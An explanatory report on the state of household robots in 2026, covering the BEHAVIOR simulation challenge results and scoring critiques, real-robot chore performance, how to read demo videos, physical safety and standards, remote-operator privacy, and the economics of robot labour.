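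Private tests also matter because they can change the ranking. Before the 2025 private test, three teams had reported higher success rates than the eventual winner on public versions of the chores. On the private versions, the runner-up, Comet, fell from 14.4% to 11.4%, while the winner rose from 11.2% to 12.4%.

### The 2026 results

The private test in 2026 had 20 versions of each of 100 chores, or 2,000 attempts. He and colleagues list the top six teams.

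| Team | Main method | Q-score | Full-task success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The North Star | Programs built by coding agents, with VLAs | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 | World action model | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | World action model | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| Anyverse | VLA with a correction system | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| Autolab | VLA that predicts future scenes | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| XYRobot | VLA that learns from practice | 0.484 | 28.9% |

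The winner, a team from Huawei, had come fourth in 2025 with a success rate of 7.6%. IF1001 is He and colleagues' own team.

The North Star partly returned to modular design, in which engineers normally have to adapt separate programs for each new chore. According to 网易's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026), a Chinese report on the contest, the team gave much of this work to a coding agent, a general-purpose AI model that writes and tests programs.

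The agent reads the instructions for a chore, studies the demonstrations and tries out movements in the simulator. It then writes a program that connects the robot's cameras to its planning and movement software and includes steps for recovering from failures. After each run, it compares the program's log with the video. If the log records a successful grasp but the video shows the object still on the table, the agent can trace the fault and change that part. It saves whatever works and can adapt it for later chores. During the test, the system runs either a finished program or a VLA, depending on the chore.

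People could correct the agent while it built a program, so the result doesn't show what it could achieve alone. Using the method in a home would also require a safe place to test programs, because the agent improves them by watching them fail.

Some other published results for 2026 are better than those from the private test. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that A²-MEAS, the correction system Anyverse entered, had a success rate of 45.4% on the public versions. It reached only 32.0% on the private test. The paper came out after the contest closed, so it may describe an improved version. The system may also have suited the public versions better. IF1001's results were nearly identical on the public versions and the private test.

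On the public versions, A²-MEAS succeeded at least once at 88 of the 100 chores. A company could therefore truthfully claim that its robot had done 88 household chores, even though the robot failed in more than half of its attempts.

### Comparing 2025 with 2026

The best success rate rose from 12% to 48%, which NetEase calls a fourfold improvement, but the organisers changed several parts of the test between the two years.

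| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chores | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated houses | 3 | 7 |
| Demonstrations | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Time limit, relative to the average demonstration | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Private attempts per chore | 10 | 20 |

A shorter time limit makes success harder, but more demonstrations give policies more to learn from. Teams in 2026 could also build on what others had published, and IF1001 trained partly on successful runs by Comet's 2025 policy. The simulator software also changed.

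The new chores do not seem to explain the improvement. On the 50 old chores, IF1001's system succeeded in 38.1% of its public attempts, more than triple the 2025 winner's 11.2%, despite the shorter time limit. It succeeded in 43.8% of its public attempts at the new chores. The comparison with 2025 is imperfect because some starting positions changed, including the height of the bacon.

The 2025 winners improved less with a similar design. On ten chores that Larchenko and colleagues reviewed in both years, full-task success rose from 20% to 36%. The robot fell over less often, but about 30 episodes each year still failed because of poor dexterity, mostly inaccurate grasping and placing. Larchenko and colleagues suggest that fewer attempts now end early, so more reach the difficult grasps.

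Robots have also become faster, at least in simulated time. On 60 chores, IF1001's faster setting averaged 211 seconds in successful attempts, compared with 313 seconds for the human demonstrations. The people were operating the simulated robot, which is much slower than doing a chore by hand. The robot's times also exclude any delay while its model calculates the next movement.

### Dropped mixers and misplaced chickens

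The contest's software checks the state of the house only at the end of an attempt. A robot that drops a mixer on the floor, picks it up and puts it in the cabinet gets the same credit as one that carries it there without dropping it.

To find out what happened along the way, Rasouli and colleagues had eight robotics experts watch 500 recordings of the 2025 winner, ten for each chore. They sorted the failures into ten types:

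- failing to grasp an object
- putting an object in the wrong place, or finding no place for it
- doing steps in the wrong order
- colliding with something
- failing at another skill, such as opening or flipping
- holding or carrying an object badly
- failing to get into position or find the target
- mistaking one object for another
- stopping in the middle of the chore
- mixing up two chores

Failed grasps affected the most chores, often because the robot needed to move a book or other flat object before gripping it. Collisions were also common, usually with furniture or objects the robot was not handling. The robot also mixed up chores, putting a chicken on the shoe rack and a shoe in the fridge.

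Rasouli and colleagues also reran the winning policy with its published parameters, random seeds and test script. On three chores, the new score differed from the published one by more than 27 percentage points. They suspect that the simulator's lighting and shadows vary slightly between runs, and that the policy is sensitive to these changes.

The success rate for a single chore can easily vary widely when robots attempt it only ten times. In IF1001's three rounds of testing, success at bringing water was 50%, then 90%, then 90%, but the average over all 100 chores stayed between 39.8% and 41.6%. The overall scores are therefore more reliable than the result for any one chore.

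Rasouli and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted score, sQ, which gives credit for a goal only if the robot also treated the object properly:

sQ = (g₁p₁h₁ + … + g_Np_Nh_N) / N

N is the number of goals. For each goal, g is 1 if the robot met it, p is 1 if an object that should stand upright does so, and h is 1 if the robot didn't drop or mishandle the object. Each is 0 otherwise, and any 0 removes the credit for that goal. In the paper's example, a robot has to put three appliances in a cabinet and close the door.

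| Goal | Met (g) | Upright (p) | Handled safely (h) | Credit in sQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put away the first appliance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Put away the second appliance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Put away the mixer | 1 | 1 | 0 (dropped) | 0 |
| Close the door | 0 (left open) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot met three of the four goals, so its Q-score is 3/4 = 0.75. Because it dropped the mixer on the way, its sQ is 2/4 = 0.50.

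Across 20 chores, the adjustment lowered the 2025 winner's average score only from 0.256 to 0.239. The robot committed nearly one violation per attempt on average, but the drop was small because many violations involved goals it failed anyway, which left no credit to remove. Rasouli and colleagues add that a robot that gets stuck early has little chance to damage anything. A more capable robot could therefore lose more points.

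A second proposed score, seQ, adds goals for objects such as chopping boards that the robot should leave undamaged and roughly in place. The winner met none of the goals for cooking cabbage but still had a seQ of 0.389, because it received credit for objects it hadn't disturbed. A robot that never moved would also earn some points, so seQ shouldn't be compared directly with an ordinary Q-score.

(Rasouli and colleagues work for Huawei, which had its own team in the contest. However, their criticism applies to the scoring of every entry, including Huawei's.)

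### Real robots, chore by chore

Tests on real robots are smaller than BEHAVIOR, and they are harder to compare because companies choose their own tasks and rules. Most results cover only part of a chore.

Folding laundry is the household task at which robots are most advanced. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 successfully folded T-shirts and shorts within 200 seconds per item over 90% of the time, and it also worked in a new home. If each item took the full 200 seconds, a load of 20 would take 67 minutes, and a robot with a 90% success rate would fold about two items badly. Many owners would accept that, since a badly folded shirt is easy to fix.

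DYNA has the longest commercial record. The company reported a 99.4% success rate for its napkin-folding robot, which implies about five bad folds among the 850 napkins it folded in 24 hours. At that pace, one machine would need about 235 days of non-stop work to fold the 200,000 towels that DYNA's robots have since folded for paying clients. The total shows that customers keep using the robots, but not how many towels a person had to refold. A household would also need help with sorting, washing, hanging and putting clothes away.

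Robots running π0.5 have tidied unfamiliar homes, though mostly in short tasks. Longer jobs remain unreliable. TidyBot put away 85% of objects in a prepared room. With the same chance of success for each object, a robot would put away ten without a mistake only about one time in five. The Mobile WAM robot succeeded at its longest task only 15% of the time.

Robots do some parts of washing dishes better than others. They have put dishes in the sink in homes that were new to them, and have washed a greasy pan. Loading a dishwasher is harder because the plates have to fit between the rack's prongs. General-purpose models successfully placed a dish in only five of 90 simulated attempts.

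Robots make drinks more reliably than meals. A robot running π*0.6 made espresso within 200 seconds in over 90% of attempts, and the robot in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* took about four minutes to make pour-over coffee. Both robots used familiar equipment, and neither had to judge whether food was cooked. In February 2026, Epoch AI put cooking simple meals at the lowest of its five stages.

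Whether a robot can handle the trash depends on how the chore is defined. IF1001's robot never failed at picking up trash in the simulator, where the job is to put cans in a bin. In a home, the chore also includes tying the bag, lifting it out without tearing it, and carrying it through doors to a bin outside. Epoch AI found that robots have significant limits at taking out the trash, even in the laboratory. The best related result on a real robot is 16 successes in 20 attempts at sorting food waste, but that robot only had to work at a table.

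### The Robot Olympics and a contest in a Beijing flat

Physical Intelligence's "Robot Olympics", its attempt at Benjie Holson's household challenges, covered a wider range of skills. The company's robots fully succeeded in about 52% of attempts but completed 72% of the steps. BEHAVIOR has a similar gap between success rates and Q-scores. The 52% and The North Star's 48.2% measure different things, because Holson's challenges test short, difficult movements on real objects, while a BEHAVIOR chore takes minutes and may involve several rooms.

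The 52% figure dates from December 2025, and robots have improved since then. But newer models such as GEN-1 and π0.7 got their best results on different tasks, so those results can't show how much higher the figure would be today.

In August 2026, the World Humanoid Robot Games held their first household event, in which 38 teams competed with real robots in a furnished Beijing apartment. Teams could earn 75 points for tidying the living room, 100 for folding clothes, and 125 for washing and hanging laundry (Tao, 2026, *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*). At some point, a voice told the robot to stop its chore, bring in a parcel and then resume.

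Judges at this event deducted points for dropped items and collisions, which corrected some of the weaknesses that Rasouli and colleagues found in BEHAVIOR. If a person intervened, the whole run counted as remote control and earned half the points. A perfect remote-controlled run would earn 150 of the 300 points and beat an autonomous robot that earned 140, so even here a team's rank does not show whether its robot worked alone.

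### How to read a demonstration

A video can show that a robot did a task once, but it may leave out the information a viewer needs to judge whether the robot could do it again at home.

Cuts in a demonstration video can hide failures. A robot that succeeds at 95% of steps would finish a 30-step chore in a single take only 21% of the time. But if its makers filmed each step separately and refilmed the failures, they would need an average of only about 32 short takes to show the whole chore. A continuous shot is much better evidence, especially if it keeps the robot's hands and the objects in view.

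Playback speed is easier to check, because companies often print it in a corner of the video. At ten times normal speed, a two-minute video shows 20 minutes of work. A robot that slow may be acceptable for folding laundry while the owner is out, but not for taking a pan off the heat.

Hidden operators are harder to detect. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, folding a shirt. A person's gloved hand moved in time with the robot's at the edge of the picture, and Musk added that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously. If the operator had been in another room, the video would not have shown the hand. The word "autonomous" also needs a definition, since a company might use it for a robot that works alone until it gets stuck and then receives help. Beijing had a stricter and clearer rule, under which one intervention changed the status of the whole run.

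The number of attempts matters just as much. IF1001's system normally succeeded about 41% of the time in its own tests. When He and colleagues picked the best result for each version of each chore across all their past runs, which used various settings, the success rate rose to 79.5%. They present this as an optimistic upper bound. A company that shows only its best takes selects results in the same way, usually without reporting its ordinary success rate. If each attempt had a 41% chance of success, three takes would produce at least one good video 79% of the time.

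A perfect record over a few attempts can also be misleading. A robot that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, its makers would need about 300 successes in a row.

Finally, a robot may have trained in the room where the video was filmed, with the same mug in the same cupboard. Most BEHAVIOR results have this weakness, because the test houses also appear in the demonstrations. Testing the robot in a home its developers have never entered is fairer. If that isn't possible, a visitor can learn a lot by moving the mug to another shelf and asking the robot to try again.

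## What do safety, privacy and price demand of a home robot?

A fence protects factory workers even when the robot arm behind it malfunctions. A household robot has to work among people and animals that nobody can train to stay clear of it. A toddler may grab its leg, or a dog may lie down behind its feet. The robot's body and software therefore have to provide the protection that a fence would.

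### How hard a home robot can hit

The harm a moving robot can do depends largely on its energy. 1X's humanoid Neo weighs 29.94 kg, according to the company's launch statement by Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), *NEO Home Robot*. Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, lists the manufacturer's walking speed as about 1.4 metres per second. With the weight rounded to 30 kg, the energy of the walking robot is

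½mv² = ½ × 30 × 1.4² ≈ 29 joules

If the robot falls over and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases

mgh = 30 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 235 joules

This is the energy of a 20 kg suitcase dropped from 1.2 metres. A fall has about eight times the energy of a collision at walking pace.

| Event | Energy |
|---|---|
| A 3.5 kg robot vacuum moves at 0.3 m/s | 0.16 J |
| A 30 kg robot walks at 1.4 m/s | 29 J |
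| The same robot walks with a 25 kg load | 54 J |
| A 15 kg robot falls, and its centre of mass drops 0.4 m | 59 J |
| A 30 kg robot falls, and its centre of mass drops 0.8 m | 235 J |
| A 30 kg robot runs at 6.2 m/s | 577 J |

The last row uses the top speed that 1X claims for Neo, for which Mchunu found little independent evidence. No chore needs that speed, so the owner would lose nothing if software limited it. The 15 kg robot is about the size of Qiyuan's Q1, which senses the turning force in its joints and limits how hard it pushes, according to China Daily.

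Padding helps because it spreads a collision over a longer distance. The average force is the energy divided by the stopping distance, so if a hard shell stops within one centimetre, 29 joules produce about 2,900 newtons. Five centimetres of soft material would reduce that to about 590 newtons. These figures assume the worst case, in which the person is pinned against a wall and can't move back. Neo has a soft lattice of plastic over its whole body, and its low gear ratios let its arms give way when someone pushes them. Both features help less in a fall, when 235 joules over the same five centimetres still average 4,700 newtons.

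A robot can also trap or squeeze someone without moving fast. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg warns that a humanoid can pinch a person who tries to pick it up. Software can reduce this risk by limiting the current in each motor and stopping a joint when it meets more resistance than expected. A 2016 ISO guideline for industrial robots that work beside people limits a steady squeeze to 140 newtons on the hand and 65 on the face. Neo's fingertips can press with up to 45 newtons, which is below both limits. But the limits were meant for adult workers and are a poor guide to how much force is safe for a toddler's fingers.

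Energy and force limits also don't account for what the robot is holding. A kitchen knife can injure someone with very little energy, and a slow, gentle arm can still pour boiling water on a child. 1X avoids part of the problem by excluding such objects. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told reporters quoted in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* that Neo can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. This restriction is sensible, but it also prevents Neo from doing most cooking.

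### Why switching off is not enough

Pressing the emergency stop on a factory arm cuts the power and brakes lock the joints, so the arm stays where it is. But a two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its ankles, hips and feet. Suppose it loses power while leaning by five degrees, with its centre of mass 0.8 metres above the floor. It will crumple if its joints go limp, or topple and land in about one second if they lock.

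A safer stop is a controlled movement, such as kneeling or lying down. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company that cleans homes with humanoids, gives its remote operators a safety mode that makes the robot lie on the floor. To lie down safely, the robot needs clear floor space, as well as working motors and a working controller, which may be the parts that failed. Goldberg told CBS News that a fallen humanoid may thrash around as it tries to stand and hit anyone nearby, and that he wouldn't want one "anywhere near a child or a baby".

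A wide wheeled base removes most of this problem. If a robot's centre of mass is 60 centimetres up and its wheels stand 25 centimetres to either side, it has to tip by about 23 degrees before it falls, and it needs no power to stand still. The usual argument for legs is that a wheeled robot can't climb stairs. But Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, says his robots can't currently walk upstairs either, so they have the risk of legs without the main benefit.

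### What the standards require

The main international standard for home robots is ISO 13482, from 2014. It covers personal care robots, including "mobile servant robots" that move around and handle objects, but excludes toys, medical devices and anything that travels faster than 20 kilometres an hour. Manufacturers must identify hazards, such as batteries, moving parts, wrong decisions by the robot, and instability while it travels, carries a load or bumps into something, and estimate the risk of each. They must then remove hazards through the design where possible, reduce the remaining risks with protective functions such as speed and force limits, and warn users about any risks that are left.

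ISO 13482 requires stability, but it was written before anyone was selling humanoids for housework. By 2025 ISO was revising it to cover service robots more generally, and another ISO group was drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that have to balance actively, on legs or otherwise. That draft addresses what counts as a safe stop for a machine that falls when it loses power, but it is for industrial sites, where an employer can train the staff. ISO standards are also voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them, so a company can sell a robot that meets neither one.

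Experience in real homes is still too limited to replace such rules. By early September 2026, Tau had cleaned just over 50 apartments (Min, 2026, *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home*). Even if nobody got hurt in 50 visits, the true injury rate could plausibly be as high as one visit in 17. KQED reports that Ray Mueller, a county official in California, has proposed permits for commercial humanoids, partly to collect data on fires and other safety problems. Permits seem a cheap way to learn how dangerous the robots are before they become common.

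### What a remote operator sees

Neo's owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through a chore it doesn't know. The expert wears a virtual reality headset, sees the home through the robot's cameras and moves its arms. The chore gets done, and 1X gets a recording it can use for training, which is one reason the company offers the service.

According to The Jerusalem Post, owners can blur people in the operator's view, mark rooms as off limits and refuse any takeover they haven't approved. Børnich admits that a security breach is always possible. He also describes privacy as a trade in which the robot can work better if owners share more data. The OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025) classifies the arrangement as a hazard, meaning that harm is plausible but hasn't happened.

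These controls have limits. Blurring works only if the software recognises a person, so it may miss someone half hidden behind a shower curtain, and it wouldn't hide a prescription on the kitchen table. Goldberg mentions that a robot's cameras might also record receipts and bills. Making a bedroom off-limits keeps it private, but then the robot can't put laundry away there.

Tau's customers give up more privacy. Min reports that cameras on the robot's head and wrists record all of every visit, while other sensors record the layout of the rooms. Tau uses the footage to train its AI and keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for its deletion. It disables the microphones, and says it doesn't sell personal information or use the footage for behavioural advertising.

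Remote operation gives a home robot's maker video of rooms such as the bathroom, and people the customer never meets can copy or search that video years later. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* recounts the defense that people already let cleaners and plumbers into their homes. This argument has some force, because most people do trust a cleaner they have met, but a cleaner leaves with only a memory of what they saw.

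### Two warnings from real robots

In 2020 iRobot was testing new Roombas with cameras in the homes of employees and paid volunteers. The images went to Scale AI, a company that pays people to label training data, and some of its contract workers in Venezuela shared screenshots of them in online groups. Eileen Guo of *MIT Technology Review* obtained 15 of the screenshots and reported on them in 2022. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a child lying on the floor.

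iRobot replied that these were development machines with hardware and software that it never sold to consumers, and that the testers had signed agreements to send video to the company. Both points matter, because ordinary Roomba owners were not exposed in this way. But nobody had to break into anything. The pictures leaked from people whose job was to look at them, and a robot that learns from home video needs many such people. When CBS News asked Koch about security, he answered that Tau has "full control" over its data because it built its own cameras, network and computers. This removes some outside companies from the chain, but it doesn't prevent an employee from taking a screenshot.

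The second case involves the Unitree G1, the humanoid that Artificial Analysis simulated in its tests of general-purpose models. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in how the G1 and several other Unitree robots join a Wi-Fi network. The owner's phone sends the network's name and password over Bluetooth. Every robot used the same built-in key to encrypt these messages, so an attacker who had the key could send a name or password with a command hidden inside it, and the robot would run the command with full control of the system. An infected robot could also find and infect other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range. Later that month Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

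A hacked humanoid could watch a household as a hacked security camera can, but it could also walk through the house and open the front door. Nobody is known to have used this flaw to hurt anyone. Still, remote operation makes such attacks harder to rule out because it is meant to let someone outside the house move the robot. A robot that works without remote help could keep its cameras and controls off the internet.

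### What buyers get in late 2026

1X began taking orders for the $20,000 Neo on 28 October 2025 and received 10,000 in five days, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026). These orders are better evidence of curiosity than of sales, because each required only a refundable $200 deposit, as SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* explains. The deposits total $2 million, while the full price of 10,000 robots is $200 million.

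In April 2026, 1X announced that its California factory was running and could make up to 10,000 robots a year. The robots it made were going mainly to 1X staff to test at home, and some customers would have to wait until after 2026. On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described Neo as "upcoming" and reported that Børnich was promising deliveries before the end of the year.

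How much Neo will do by itself is also uncertain. Børnich has acknowledged that human operators will do most of the work at first. In May 2026, Notebookcheck found that 1X had not specified which functions would work autonomously at launch. Early buyers are therefore paying for the robot, the work of its remote operators and software improvements that 1X has promised.

Some households can already rent a robot instead.

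| Service | Price | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Tau Robotics, San Francisco and Los Angeles | $30 an hour for each robot | A robot with its own remote operator |
| Gatsby, San Francisco | $150 a visit | A robot, with remote help for the harder parts |
| 58.com and X Square, China | 149 yuan ($22) for three hours | A wheeled robot and a human cleaner together |

Tau began its visits in late July 2026. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that Tau still accepts only selected applicants, and that visits last one to three hours and usually involve two robots. In September, Tau charged per robot, and a pair cost $60 an hour. Koch says vacuuming already works "pretty well" and that wiping a kitchen counter is "pretty doable". Goldberg told the same reporters that he would be very surprised if the robots did anything close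 to a useful job of cleaning a house. Tau admits that its robots are slower and less capable than a human cleaner.

The other two services also depend on people. Gatsby uses remote operators, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*, although the company claims to have completed one clean autonomously in May (The Gadgeteer, 2026). In China, the cleaner Lin Meiqiong said her robot partner had "reduced the workload a bit" (AFP, *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China’s living rooms*, 2026). AFP calls such services largely a way to gather data, which probably explains why a robot and a person together cost about $7 an hour.

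Few humanoid robots go to homes. The research firm IDC counted about 18,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to China's National Business Daily. Entertainment and commercial shows accounted for 36.8%, education and research for 24.6%, and households for a very small share. Barclays estimates 15,000 for the same year, with 90% in industrial settings. The two breakdowns can't both describe the same set of machines, because IDC's first two categories leave at most 38.6% for industry.

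The totals for 2026 don't agree either. According to a Chinese industry report, China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, while Counterpoint Research, cited in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, estimates just over 38,000 worldwide by the end of September. Analysts evidently disagree about what counts as a humanoid or a shipment. None of the counts points to a large household market.

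### What an hour of robot work costs

A $20,000 home robot used ten hours a week for five years runs for 2,600 hours, so its purchase price works out to about $7.70 an hour. Renting Neo at $499 a month for the same hours would cost about $11.50 an hour. Electricity adds about four cents an hour, at Neo's average power use and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Repair costs are harder to estimate. SlashGear reports a three-year warranty, so the owner would pay for repairs in the last two years. If those repairs cost a tenth of the purchase price each year, they would add about $1.50 to the robot's hourly cost, averaged over its whole life.

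Remote help can cost far more than the machine. If an operator costs w dollars an hour and works for a share r of the robot's time, the cost of a robot hour is

C = P/H + rw

where P is the price and H is the number of hours the robot works in its life. A robot hour is also worth less than an hour of a person's work if the robot is slow. The table uses a hypothetical $20 an hour for the operator, and a robot that takes three times as long as a person.

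| Share of time with an operator | Cost of one robot hour | Cost of work a person would do in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.69 | $23.08 |
| 10% | $9.69 | $29.08 |
| 50% | $17.69 | $53.08 |
| All | $27.69 | $83.08 |

Somebody has to pay for the operator even if it isn't the customer. An operator working the whole time would cost $52,000 in wages per robot over the five years, more than twice what 1X charges for Neo. The company can afford that for a few early homes, especially if it values the recordings, but not for 10,000 unless the robots soon learn to work mostly alone.

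Tau's business has the same weakness. Each robot costs $50,000 to make. If one lasts three years and does 40 hours of paid work every week, the machine costs about $8 an hour. The operator adds $20, bringing the total to $28 and leaving $2 of the $30 fee for repairs, the minivan and all other costs. At 20 paid hours a week, the total would be $36, and Tau would lose money on every visit. Koch expects to phase out the operators in about 2028 or 2029, and the $30 price makes most sense if Tau is counting on that.

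Fortune (2025) makes a more favourable comparison. It puts a housekeeper at about $170 to $220 a visit, so weekly visits at $220 would add up to the price of a Neo in less than two years. But this comparison only holds if the robot does everything the housekeeper does. If it vacuums and folds the towels but can't clean the oven or make the beds, the household may still want the housekeeper.

Supervising a robot also takes the owner's time. If every hour of robot work required ten minutes of checking and rescuing, the owner would lose about 87 hours a year. Tau requires an adult to stay at home for the whole visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. This undermines one of the better arguments for slow robots, that their speed hardly matters if they work while everyone is out.

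### Did price or technology hold home robots back?

Economics may partly explain why home robots have lagged. A factory that ran the same $20,000 robot 16 hours a day, six days a week, for five years would pay about 80 cents an hour for it, around a tenth of what the household pays. The factory also saves wages, while most households do their own chores, so a robot saves them time but no money. Koch says that many of Tau's first customers had rarely or never hired cleaners before, which suggests that some people will pay to save that time, though perhaps not as much as $50,000.

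Factories and warehouses could therefore buy robots when they were expensive, and their purchases paid for better ones. Epoch AI puts the warehouse robot market alone at $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Households had no comparable reason to buy clumsy early robots. Even now, National Business Daily puts the hardware cost of a high-performance humanoid at 300,000 to 600,000 yuan, or roughly $44,000 to $89,000.

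This explains why industry got robots first, but not why nobody else got them. If price had been the main obstacle, very rich people would have had robot housekeepers for years, as they had cars and private planes before most people could afford either. They didn't, because no such robot was for sale. The Berkeley robot that folded towels in 2010 was a PR2, a research machine that sold for $400,000, and it was too slow to be much use in a home even if it had been free. Households also readily spend $20,000 on a car when they need one.

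Tau's visits partly test this question, because a person steers the robot and supplies the judgement it lacks. With that help, a $50,000 machine can do enough cleaning for some people to pay for it, so a large part of what is missing is software. But even with a person steering, the robot is slower than a human cleaner, so it would also need better hands and better controls.

The cost formula suggests, roughly, that dependence on operators is now a larger obstacle than price. If a household's robot needs an operator all the time, halving the purchase price would save $3.85 an hour, while making the robot autonomous would save $20. Price becomes the larger obstacle only once the robot needs an operator for less than about a fifth of its working time. Doubling the robot's speed would halve the cost of every chore.
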